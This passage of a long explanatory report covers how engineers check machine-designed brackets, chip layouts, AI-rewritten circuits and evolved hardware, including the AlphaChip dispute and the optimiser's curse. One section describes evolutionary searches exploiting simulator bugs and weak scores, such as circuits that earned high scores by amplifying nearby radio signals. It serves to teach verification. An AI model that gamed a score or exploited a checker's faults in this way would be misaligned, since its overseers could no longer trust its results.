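| Engineers, version 4 | 0.18 | 108 | 60.7 |
| Software, for milling | 0.20 | 147 | 14.8 |
| Software, for printing | 0.20 | 177 | 11.2 |

McClelland claims a threefold improvement by comparing the software's designs with version 3, which met neither the mass target nor the frequency requirement. Version 4 met both, and its frequency per kilogram was 600, against 740 for the milled design. But version 4 couldn't readily be milled or printed, so the software's clearest advantage was finding a good shape that a workshop could make. The comparison also covers only one problem, and McClelland himself did the stress analysis for the human designs.

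In McClelland's tests of the finished brackets, the model predicted vibration much better than strength. The lowest natural frequencies of the three brackets he vibrated were within 3 per cent of the predictions. The loads at which brackets failed were generally more than 200 per cent higher than predicted, probably because the prediction relied on the highest stress at any single point of the model. These errors were on the safe side in this case, but the model also ranked the brackets wrongly. The milled bracket was significantly stronger than the printed ones, although the model had predicted the opposite. McClelland suspects the figures for the printed metals, which came from the manufacturers' data sheets.

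Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues (2026), in *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)*, credit McClelland with designing the "transfer box" that joins the refrigerated instrument to the telescope. It seems to be the large titanium mount that he lists among his evolved structures. EXCITE's test flight on 31 August 2024 lasted ten hours, about five of them near an altitude of 40 kilometres. The team recovered the payload without significant damage and is preparing for an Antarctic flight in the southern summer of 2026–27. Antarctic flights last more than a week on average.

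The structural problem on that flight came from a more ordinary part. The telescope could tilt only between about 45° and 57° above the horizon, instead of the intended 22° to 57°. Rehm and colleagues believe that aluminium housings shrank in the cold and squeezed the steel bearings inside them out of shape. The team remade the housings in steel and tested the mechanism down to −60 °C.

### Optimised and printed parts in aircraft

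Weight savings like those at Goddard are common in demonstrations. ESA's *3D-printed bracket for antenna support* (2014) describes a redesigned bracket that passed a vibration test and was 46 per cent lighter than one that had flown in space. Getting such parts into airliners has been harder.

The best-known attempt is the "bionic partition" for the Airbus A320, a wall between the cabin and the galley that also supports a folding seat for the crew. According to Autodesk, whose software generated the design, the partition had to stay within strict limits on weight, stress and movement in a crash at 16 times gravity. Airbus (2016) put the weight saving at 45 per cent, or 30 kilograms. Industry EMEA's *Autodesk and Airbus demonstrate the impact of generative design* calls the original version, which was to be printed in metal, a proof of concept, and reports that the state of the manufacturing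 market and the requirements for materials required another process. Engineers enter the manufacturing method as one of the limits at the start, so changing it late can mean designing the part again.

Airliners now carry large printed titanium parts. Airbus (2026) has begun fitting them around the cargo door of the A350, but describes them as "functionally and geometrically identical" to the forged parts they replace. Regulators in Europe and the United States have also certified a printed fitting for the A350's frame, which 3D ADEPT's *Norsk Titanium and Airbus deepen their partnership to scale RPD technology* describes as the largest printed airframe part with both approvals, and the one with the highest classification. These approvals are good evidence that regulators will accept printed titanium, but little evidence about whether they would accept an unfamiliar shape. Airbus hopes to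 take that step later by merging several components into a single optimised one.

### How opaque are these structures?

McClelland told NASA that his parts look "somewhat alien and weird" but make sense once people see them in function. Engineers can usually tell what each member does by plotting the stress in the finished part and following the load from where it enters to the bolts that hold the part. Engineers at Goddard also use the software to choose where bolts should go. They fix a large surface in place, run the optimiser, and put the bolts where thick members form.

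The mathematics supports such explanations. Once the loop has settled, removing a little material from any solid element would raise the compliance by at least some minimum amount per unit of volume, and that minimum is the same throughout the part. An engineer can check this for any element. The method is also easy to inspect, and the complete program for it that Ole Sigmund published in 2001 is only 99 lines long. These structures are much less opaque than the ST5 antenna, whose bends had no comparable reason behind them.

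It is harder to explain why a part has one layout rather than another. Under SIMP, a little material added to an empty region provides almost no stiffness, so the program may never build a new member there even if a complete one would help. The result can therefore depend on where the search starts and how finely the engineer divides the space. In one of McClelland's examples, smaller elements led to a stiffer part with a more complicated shape.

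More seriously, the explanation covers only the loads that someone entered. A stress plot of the single vertical bar would look ideal, with the same stress at every point, and would not show that a second bar was missing. McClelland calls this "garbage in / garbage out", and argues that human designs are no more robust against unplanned loads. EXCITE's bearings support that view. His brackets also had such low stresses that they could take far more than the expected load. Still, a conventional part often has solid metal where no listed load passes, and this metal, which an optimiser is good at removing, sometimes helps by accident.

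McClelland also argues that his process prevents mistakes by cutting out the handovers between designer, analyst and machinist. That is plausible, but each of those people also has a chance to ask about a load the others forgot. NASA's *Text-to-Spaceship* (2026) describes his plan to pass plain-language requirements through automated design, analysis and manufacturing. Under that plan, a second engineer would need to review the list of loads before the software runs, since fewer people would have a reason to look at it afterwards.

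## Checking machine-made chip layouts and circuits

Chip designers start from a firmer position than McClelland's engineers, who had to estimate which loads a bracket would meet. Before anyone arranges the parts of a chip, engineers have written down what its logic must do in a language that a computer can read, so a program can check whether the finished layout does the same thing. Establishing that a layout is a good one is much harder, and people have argued about that since 2021, when Google researchers described a layout method in *Nature* that Google now calls AlphaChip.

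### How AlphaChip places blocks

Floorplanning means deciding where the large blocks of a chip go. These blocks, called macros, are mostly memories. The rest of the chip consists of standard cells, tiny circuits that each compute a simple function or store one bit. Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides of the dispute use as a test case, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. The macros' positions matter because long wires delay signals and take more power to drive. There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

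Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how AlphaChip goes about it:

1. It divides the chip's area into a grid and gathers the standard cells into several hundred clusters.
2. A neural network, the agent, takes the macros one at a time and chooses a grid square for the centre of each.
3. Once all the macros are down, a simpler program places the clusters, roughly as if springs pulled connected parts together.
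4. The program calculates a score called the proxy cost and gives the agent its negative as a reward. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, the score is

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of points that a wire must join, and adds the rectangle's width to its height. Density is high when cells crowd together, and congestion is high when more wires have to cross an area than it has room for. The program scales all three measures, then adds the wirelength, half the density and half the congestion to get the proxy cost. A layout with a wirelength of 0.067, a density of 0.848 and a congestion of 0.833 has a proxy cost of 0.067 + 0.424 + 0.417 = 0.908.

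The designers want a fast, small chip that uses little power, but they can't measure these qualities for a layout until other software has placed every cell and drawn every wire. That process is too slow to repeat for each of the agent's many attempts.

Google also trains the agent on other blocks before giving it a new one. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), written by three of AlphaChip's inventors, calls this pre-training the method's key advantage. It reports that an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach the result a pre-trained agent produced in six.

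### What sign-off checks

Commercial software turns the floorplan into a complete layout. It positions the standard cells, builds the network that carries the clock signal, draws the wires, and adds or replaces cells to speed up slow connections. The layout then goes through sign-off, the final checks before manufacture.

In one check, a program measures every shape in the layout against the factory's design rules, such as the narrowest wire the factory can print and the smallest gap it can leave between two wires. If a gap is too small, the wires may touch and short-circuit.

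The timing check asks whether every signal arrives in time. At each tick of the clock, storage cells called flip-flops release their values, which pass through some logic and must reach the next flip-flops before the next tick. The time to spare is called the slack:

slack = clock period − (release time + delay in logic and wires + set-up time).

Suppose the clock ticks every 850 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A flip-flop takes 60 picoseconds to release its value, the logic and wires take 700, and the value must reach the next flip-flop 40 picoseconds before the next tick. This leaves 50 picoseconds of slack. If the floorplan puts a memory further away and the longer wire adds 120 picoseconds, the slack falls to −70, and the chip may compute wrong results at that speed.

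The program adds up such delays along every path, so it needs no test inputs. It repeats the sum for slow and fast transistors and for different temperatures and voltages, and checks that no signal arrives too early. The delays come from models of the cells and wires, so errors in those models can make the timing results wrong.

Another program compares the layout with the schematic. It identifies every transistor and connection from the drawn shapes, then checks that they form the network the designers intended.

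Finally, equivalence checking compares that network with the designers' original description of the logic, called register-transfer-level (RTL) code. Suppose the original computes "(a and b) or (a and c)", and the finished circuit computes "a and (b or c)". The checker feeds both results into an imaginary gate that outputs 1 only when they differ, then tries to prove that no input can produce a 1. This example has only eight possible inputs, so a person could try them all.

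A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A simulator testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler, in *Scalability Matters*, point out that simulation covers a smaller share of cases as the numbers get wider, while formal methods, which prove a result for every input, can become impractically slow. They propose splitting a processor's arithmetic unit into its separate instructions. They show that the verification work then grows at a manageable rate, and verified instructions on numbers of up to 128 bits.

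The schematic comparison and the equivalence check together show that the layout carries out the logic it was given. They work as well on AlphaChip's layouts as on a person's, because their results don't depend on how the layout was produced. An engineer can be sure that a memory connects to the right wires without knowing why it is in one corner.

But the checks take the original description as correct. Suppose a circuit should round halves to the nearest even number, so that 2.5 becomes 2, but an engineer writes code that always rounds halves up. The layout will turn 2.5 into 3 and pass every check, because it matches the code. Sign-off also accepts a huge number of layouts of the same circuit and does not show which is best.

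### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's main evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, a Google AI chip whose design went to the factory in August 2020. TPU v5p had 15 a year later, and Trillium had 25 in October 2022. Google also adopted seven in its Axion processors in 2024.

Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements rather than the proxy cost, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This was a sensible test, but outsiders can't repeat it, because the blocks are Google's property and, according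 to Goldie and colleagues, standard software licences forbid public comparisons with the commercial programs.

Cheng and colleagues tried to test the method in public. Their first study, in 2023, found that it did worse than simulated annealing, a much older technique. Goldie and colleagues replied that the study had not run their method as *Nature* described it:

| | *Nature* paper | First study by Cheng and colleagues |
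|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours, on 20 blocks | None |
| Collectors (programs that gather practice runs for the agent) | 512 | 26 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | 16 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nm | 45 nm and 12 nm |

They also complained that the critics had stopped training too early. These objections were serious, especially the one about the lack of pre-training, because the critics had tested the method without the prior experience it is supposed to learn from.

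For their updated assessment, Cheng and colleagues ran new experiments that meet most of these objections. They started from the pre-trained agent that Google released in August 2024, used 256 collectors, doubled the recommended amount of training and added test cases in 7 nm technology. They kept to 8 GPUs, citing a paper by Google's own researchers that had found this enough. On the one test block that Google has made public, their AlphaChip runs reached proxy costs of 0.761 with pre-training and 0.772 without it, both better than Google's published reference result, which works out at 0.787. This makes it unlikely that they ran the program badly.

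They also strengthened the annealing program. Simulated annealing starts with an arrangement of the macros and repeatedly makes a random change, such as swapping two of them. It keeps every change that lowers the proxy cost, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At the starting temperature of 0.005, it keeps a change that adds 0.005 to the cost 37 per cent of the time. At a tenth of that temperature, it keeps such a change about once in 22,000 tries. Accepting more of these increases early on helps the search get out of poor arrangements. The program ran eighty copies of the search at once and, at nine points in the run, replaced them all with duplicates of the best eight.

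These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in an academic version of 7 nm technology:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.044 | 11.4 | 1,609 | −226 | −2,044 | 56 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 | 1,569 | −201 | −1,449 | 58 |
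| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 | 1,547 | −120 | −425 | 10 |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.5 | 1,536 | −89 | −357 | Under 12 |

Total negative slack is the sum of the shortfalls of signals that arrive late, so values nearer zero are better. The target clock period was 850 picoseconds, or 1,176 megahertz. With a worst slack of −201 picoseconds, the pre-trained AlphaChip layout would need a period of 1,051 picoseconds, or about 951 megahertz. The human's layout could run at about 1,065 megahertz.

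BlackParrot was one of AlphaChip's poorer cases. Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and had a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had better total negative slack in six by the paper's count, though the results table seems to show five. On Ariane in the same 7 nm technology, AlphaChip's total negative slack was −105 nanoseconds, against −141 for annealing and −82 for the human, and it used less wire than the human.

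The timing figures also vary a lot by chance. On Ariane, nine runs of AlphaChip without pre-training gave totals from −60 to −355 nanoseconds, and three of those runs had the same random seed. Ten annealing runs gave totals from −37 to −141. A gap like the one between −105 and −141 could easily be chance. The case for annealing is therefore fairly strong on wirelength and computing resources but weak on timing. The human experts have the clearer lead, because Cheng and colleagues found that the experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six cases with large designs.

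The new experiments partly support Google on pre-training. On a block made of four copies of Google's test case, with 532 macros, AlphaChip never learned to produce good layouts when trained from scratch. With Google's pre-training, it reached a proxy cost of 0.707. Annealing still reached a slightly lower cost, 0.693, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

Goldie and colleagues had also objected to comparisons with a commercial program from Cadence released years after their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the program on Ariane. Version 19.1, from a line introduced in 2019, produced a layout with 0.88 metres of wire, compared with 1.01 metres for AlphaChip, but with slightly worse timing.

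Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip, while Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip outperformed, according to the *Nature* paper. Another critic, Igor Markov of the chip-software company Synopsys, accused the Google researchers of misconduct, which they deny.

*Nature* added an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and had it reviewed again. A year later it published an addendum and removed the note. Goldie and colleagues quote a private message in which an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". That is a good answer to the charge that the paper was unsound, but it doesn't settle which method is better now, and the review ended before the critics published their new experiments. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the paper's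 claims. They also say its code and data are still not fully available. Google disagrees about the code, although it supplies two parts only as finished programs that people can run but not read.

### Whether the proxy cost predicts a good chip

In the BlackParrot table, the human's layout has the worst proxy cost but the best final results. Its density and congestion scores were poor, yet the software still drew its wires about as cleanly as those in the other layouts.

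Cheng and colleagues tested the score more systematically. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with proxy costs below 1.0, completed each one, and compared the ranking by proxy cost with the rankings by final results. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Final measurement | Correlation with proxy cost | Share of pairs in the same order |
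|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst slack | 0.051 | 53% |

If there are no ties, the third column follows from the second, because a correlation of τ means that (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs agree. With only 30 layouts, correlations of up to about 0.25 can easily arise by chance. So the proxy cost gives some information about wirelength and power, but it predicts timing hardly better than chance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is not a sound target for optimisation.

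Goldie and colleagues were responding to an earlier version of this study, on 45 nm technology, which had also found mostly weak positive correlations. They argue that machine learning often succeeds with such scores, as when language models train by predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to being useful. They also object that the study left out layouts with high proxy costs. This objection is statistically fair, because leaving out the bad layouts makes any correlation look weaker, and the score may be quite good at telling a bad layout from a decent one.

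A well-trained agent spends its later effort choosing among decent layouts, and the score seems to be a poor guide to their timing. A chip team can compensate by completing several of the best candidates and choosing from their final measurements. The ST5 group did something similar when it checked its best antennas with a more accurate model of the satellite's deck.

### Why a layout can be safe but not the best

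Sign-off checks a layout against fixed limits. Showing that the layout is better than others requires comparing it with good alternatives on the same block, with equal care and enough repeated runs. An engineer can therefore accept an AlphaChip layout without taking a side in the dispute.

In the public tests, nearly all of the completed layouts, from every method, satisfied the design rules. The exception was one large 7 nm design, where every method's layout had some spacing violations, fewer than 200 in each, because the test case had an error in its description of a few of the macros' connections. The layouts differed in how much wire and power they used and how fast they could run. All of them, including those by human experts, missed their timing targets, so none was ready for manufacture at the intended speed. In a real project, engineers would speed up the slow paths or lower the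 clock speed before sign-off.

If Google is wrong about AlphaChip's superiority, the result is some extra power use, a slower chip or wasted computing time, but its chips still compute correctly. Google has good reason to avoid even those problems, so its growing use of the layouts is evidence that they are competitive. Goldie and colleagues say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was outperforming human experts.

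The dispute has little to do with whether engineers can understand the layouts. Annealing also produces layouts with no stated reason for each macro's position, because it finds them through millions of random changes. An engineer can trace any single path through either kind of layout and see why it is fast or slow, but that does not explain the whole arrangement.

### Circuits rewritten by AI

AlphaChip moves blocks around and leaves the logic alone. Newer systems rewrite the logic itself, which makes equivalence checking much more important.

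In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its program AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit intended for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code and an evolutionary search to keep the best. According to DeepMind's white paper, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit was still correct, and software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. Engineers can easily explain this kind of change. For example, two 8-bit numbers add up to at most 510, which fits in 9 bits, so if a circuit sets aside 12 bits for the sum, three of them are always zero and can be removed.

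In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, about its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and its work with the chipmaker AMD. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its models' changes reduced the standard-cell area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13 per cent and of its matrix unit by about 10 per cent. The whole chip did not necessarily shrink by as much.

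A redesigned adder took up about 15 per cent less area and still produced its answer after two clock ticks. A redesigned multiplier saved about the same area but produced its answer after one tick instead of two. The basic kind of equivalence check pairs up the flip-flops in the old and new circuits, so it doesn't work if a redesign removes some of them. A checker must instead compare the circuits' answers while allowing for the difference in delay. Engineers also have to make sure that the rest of the chip reads the answer one tick earlier. Even without a change in timing, multipliers are notoriously hard to verify formally.

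凤凰网 reports that the models used Synopsys tools to check that their changes preserved the circuits' function, and that tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. A formal check can cover every possible input, but it relies on a model of the circuit. Testing the chip itself avoids that reliance, though it can cover only a tiny share of the inputs.

OpenAI had already published measurements of the working chip in August. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as competing systems. That comparison covers the whole chip, its memory, network and software, so it doesn't show how much the rewritten circuits contributed. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production at the time.

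It is less clear how well OpenAI's engineers understand the changes. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president described applying large amounts of computing power to components that people had already optimised, until the model found its own improvements. He said human designers would have needed weeks to find these. This suggests that experts could work out the changes themselves, and engineers can read the rewritten code line by line, which they can't usefully do with a neural network. But reading the code may not show why one arrangement of gates is smaller than another. Engineers can rely on the equivalence check for correctness and measure the area directly, so they may see little reason to find out.

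At AMD, the models rewrote the code for important parts of the company's leading graphics processor. Some of these parts improved by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says the work took under five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in parts of a future central processor. The evidence for the newest changes presumably still comes from design software, since finished chips take months to arrive.

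OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task the models improved an existing design, and in the other they wrote a processor from a description in words. All five models scored higher when they started from the description. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's warning that a model that starts from scratch can leave out features such as performance counters or some of the extra instructions, so its higher score does not necessarily mean a better product. An equivalence check against the original processor would expose such omissions. When a model designs something new, there is no original to compare it with, so engineers have to turn every sentence of the description into a test or a property that a program can prove.

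## Checking the simulator against the built article

A program can prove that two circuits compute the same function, but it can't prove that a real antenna will radiate well or that a real bracket will hold. Until engineers can build and measure a design, they have to rely on a simulator, so they need to know how large its errors are. Those errors tend to exaggerate the performance of a design selected by a search more than that of one picked in advance.

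### Verification and validation

A simulator can be wrong because the program solves its equations inaccurately, or because the equations don't match the world. Engineers use verification to check the solution and validation to check the equations against the world.

Take a simple program that calculates how a weight bounces on a spring. It moves forward in short time steps and treats the speed and the force as constant during each one. Without friction, a real weight would keep all its energy. In the program, every step multiplies the energy by

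1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of a step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and doubles after 70 steps. With steps a tenth as long, it grows by only about 7 per cent over the same time. An engineer can therefore verify the solution by shortening the steps until the answer stops changing. But if the real spring gets stiffer as it stretches and the equations leave this out, shorter steps won't help. Someone has to measure a spring.

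NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as NASA-STD-7009B, provides a scale for grading both kinds of evidence. NASA wrote the original version partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia shuttle accident. It adapted some definitions from V&V 10, a standard for structural simulations from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In shortened form, the levels are:

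| Level | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reliable methods cover the whole model, and all errors are within the project's limits | Results agree with the real system in its operating environment, over the full range and for every output |
| 3 | Rigorous methods cover the whole model, and all important errors are within limits | Results agree with the real system in a representative environment, over much of the range and for every important output |
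| 2 | Documented methods cover the whole model, and most important errors are within limits | Results agree with a representative system for some important outputs |
| 1 | Informal checks, with some record of success | The problem is clear and the model's concepts suit it |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Engineers must meet every condition of a level to claim it. NASA also advises them not to combine the grades, so thorough verification can't make up for weak validation.

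A model is validated only over the range of inputs where someone has compared it with measurements, and this range can differ between outputs. McClelland's model predicted his brackets' vibration far better than their strength, so checking only the vibration would have given an engineer no reason to trust the strength figures.

Designs found by search are especially likely to fall outside the validated range. Engineers have mostly checked their simulators against conventional designs, and people use search because it may find unconventional ones.

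### The optimiser's curse

Even if a simulator's overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, a search will tend to choose a design whose performance the simulator overestimates, because overestimated designs are more likely to rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate.

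Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write s for a design's simulated performance and t for its true performance. Let a be the design that the search chooses and b the one that is truly best. Then

s(a) − t(a) ≥ s(b) − t(b),

because a has the higher simulated performance and b has the higher true performance. The simulator is right about b on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the simulator overrates the winner, must therefore average zero or more.

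The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates. If n candidates are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winner's average overrating is

σ ∫ z n Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(z) dz,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of it that lies below z. For a simulator with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, this gives:

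| Candidates | Average overrating, in standard deviations | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 9.7% |

An ordinary safety margin may be too small for a design chosen because it scored best in simulation. If an engineer picked designs without looking at the simulator's results, a margin of 4 per cent, or two standard deviations of the simulator's error, would cover the overrating of about 98 in 100. The top scorer among 1,000 equally good candidates would almost always be overrated by more than 4 per cent.

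The table shows an extreme case, because real candidates are not equally good. When one design is clearly better than the rest, the search usually chooses it on its merits. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for unequal candidates, which had been too low. For three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overrating is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. It falls to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

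A simulator also tends to make similar errors on similar designs. If it overrates every candidate by 5 per cent, it overrates the winner by 5 per cent too, and the search adds nothing to that. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all 1,000 candidates, the extra overrating from the search falls from 6.5 to 4.6 per cent.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose the candidates' true performance has a standard deviation of 1 per cent and the simulator's error has one of 2 per cent. An engineer should then believe only 1²/(1² + 2²), or a fifth, of any apparent advantage over the average design. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates would look about 7.2 per cent better than average but would really be about 1.4 per cent better. Ben-Haim objects that this method requires knowing the probability distributions. For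 an unfamiliar kind of design, people may have little idea how much the candidates truly differ until they have built several.

### Searches that find a simulator's faults

A search can also do worse than the table suggests. The formula treats the candidates as random draws, but an evolutionary algorithm keeps varying whatever scored well. If the simulator's error grows as designs change in some direction, the algorithm may keep going in that direction. Simulators can also have faults that greatly affect a few strange designs but don't affect ordinary ones.

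The spring program has such a fault. For a slow machine with ωh = 0.01, the false gain in energy over 70 steps is only 0.7 per cent, which a designer might never notice. A search that used this program to find the robot that travels farthest would probably favour robots with fast-vibrating parts, because the program would give them false energy, and none of these robots would work when built.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary algorithms in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In some cases, which they call "unintended debugging", the algorithm exploited software or hardware bugs unknown to the researchers. They distinguish these from cases in which the score was a poor measure of the goal, as AlphaChip's proxy cost seems to be of timing.

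The accounts are good evidence that such exploits happen, but not of how often. Researchers had usually fixed the bug and moved on without publishing, and Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were interesting. They also warn that the results look more predictable in hindsight than they were. An engineer who plans to list a simulator's faults before running a search should expect to miss some.

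### Testing every candidate in real hardware

Working without a simulator avoids its errors but creates a different problem. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit by testing every candidate on a real field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. The circuit had to give one steady output for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone.

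The task was hard because Thompson allowed only 100 cells, no clock and no outside components. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. Each circuit's score depended on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The algorithm tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, at about five seconds per candidate, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

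To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values. Most could be fixed without any effect, which left 32. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

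The circuit worked perfectly only within the temperature range, about 10 °C wide, in which it had evolved. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. It also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

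The circuit depends on a physical effect nobody has fully explained. According to Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, its timing may come from parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a chip's wiring and components. An engineer who simulated the circuit as ordinary digital logic would leave out the effect that makes it work.

Layzell ran similar experiments with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The aim was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, in this case at 25 kilohertz. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

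Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to earn a good score during the two milliseconds of sampling. These circuits would presumably have had no such signals to amplify in a room without computers.

Even the real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and restarted only after the computer set the switches again. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed a typical oscillator's frequency by up to 30 per cent. Bird and Layzell also report that simulated versions failed to oscillate, although the simulation included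 all the expected parasitic capacitance.

A hardware test gives a true result for the article tested, in the room where it was tested. When engineers use that result to predict performance elsewhere, it is an estimate with its own errors, and a search will favour designs that benefit from those errors. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. Testing in several rooms, including one without computers, would have exposed the radio in the same way.

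### Princeton's wireless chips

In December 2024 a Princeton group led by Kaushik Sengupta published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing parts of wireless chips. Much of the difficulty is in designing the shapes of the metal that guides high-frequency signals. According to the abstract of the group's earlier work, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers usually start with a known arrangement of functional elements and adjust its dimensions. Such a design has a rationale because each element has a purpose.

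The Princeton method can start from a random structure instead. According to James (2025), a neural network predicts the structure's electromagnetic behaviour, and a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, refines the structure. The network is a surrogate model, a fast approximation trained to imitate a slower simulator. It saves a great deal of time because accurately calculating the fields is too slow to repeat for every candidate.

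The surrogate adds another source of error. Even a grid of 12 by 12 squares, each either metal or empty, has 2¹⁴⁴ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁴³. The network can train on only a tiny fraction of them, and the genetic algorithm may produce patterns unlike any in the training data. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a review of the field, finds that engineers use surrogates mostly in optimisation, where the optimiser's curse applies.

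Under NASA's standard, engineers can validate a surrogate against a more accurate simulation only if that simulation meets the conditions for the same level. Even perfect agreement with an unvalidated simulator is therefore no evidence that the surrogate is right about the chip. Engineers need the surrogate's prediction, the full simulator's prediction and a measurement for the same design. A difference between the two predictions suggests an error in the surrogate, while a difference between the full simulator's prediction and the measurement suggests a problem with the simulated physics, the manufacturing or the test equipment.

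Designs made in this way can succeed. The Princeton group's conference paper *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) presents an amplifier with a bandwidth of 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) used the same combination of a neural-network surrogate and a genetic algorithm to design two amplifiers, which they had made. These are stronger evidence than any number of simulated designs. But a successful amplifier shows mainly that the selected design was good enough, and the surrogate may still be unreliable for the next one.

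Sengupta has said that humans "cannot really understand" the group's structures. If this means that nobody can say why each square is metal or empty, it is probably true, and it puts the structures in the same position as the ST5 antenna. Engineers can still calculate the fields in any finished pattern, and unlike Thompson's circuit, these structures came from models of known physics. "Cannot" may be too strong, since few people have tried. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) uses the Princeton framework to study whether language models can recognise a circuit in such patterns.

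Sengupta has also said that human designers must still correct pitfalls in the method's results. This is consistent with the first remark, because an engineer can find a fault without having a rationale for the design. For instance, a full simulation may show that an amplifier loses power at one frequency. Repairing the fault is harder than finding it. The engineer would know which element to adjust in a conventional circuit, but with a pixelated one may have to change the score or the limits and run the search again, which could introduce a different fault.

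### Sleipner A

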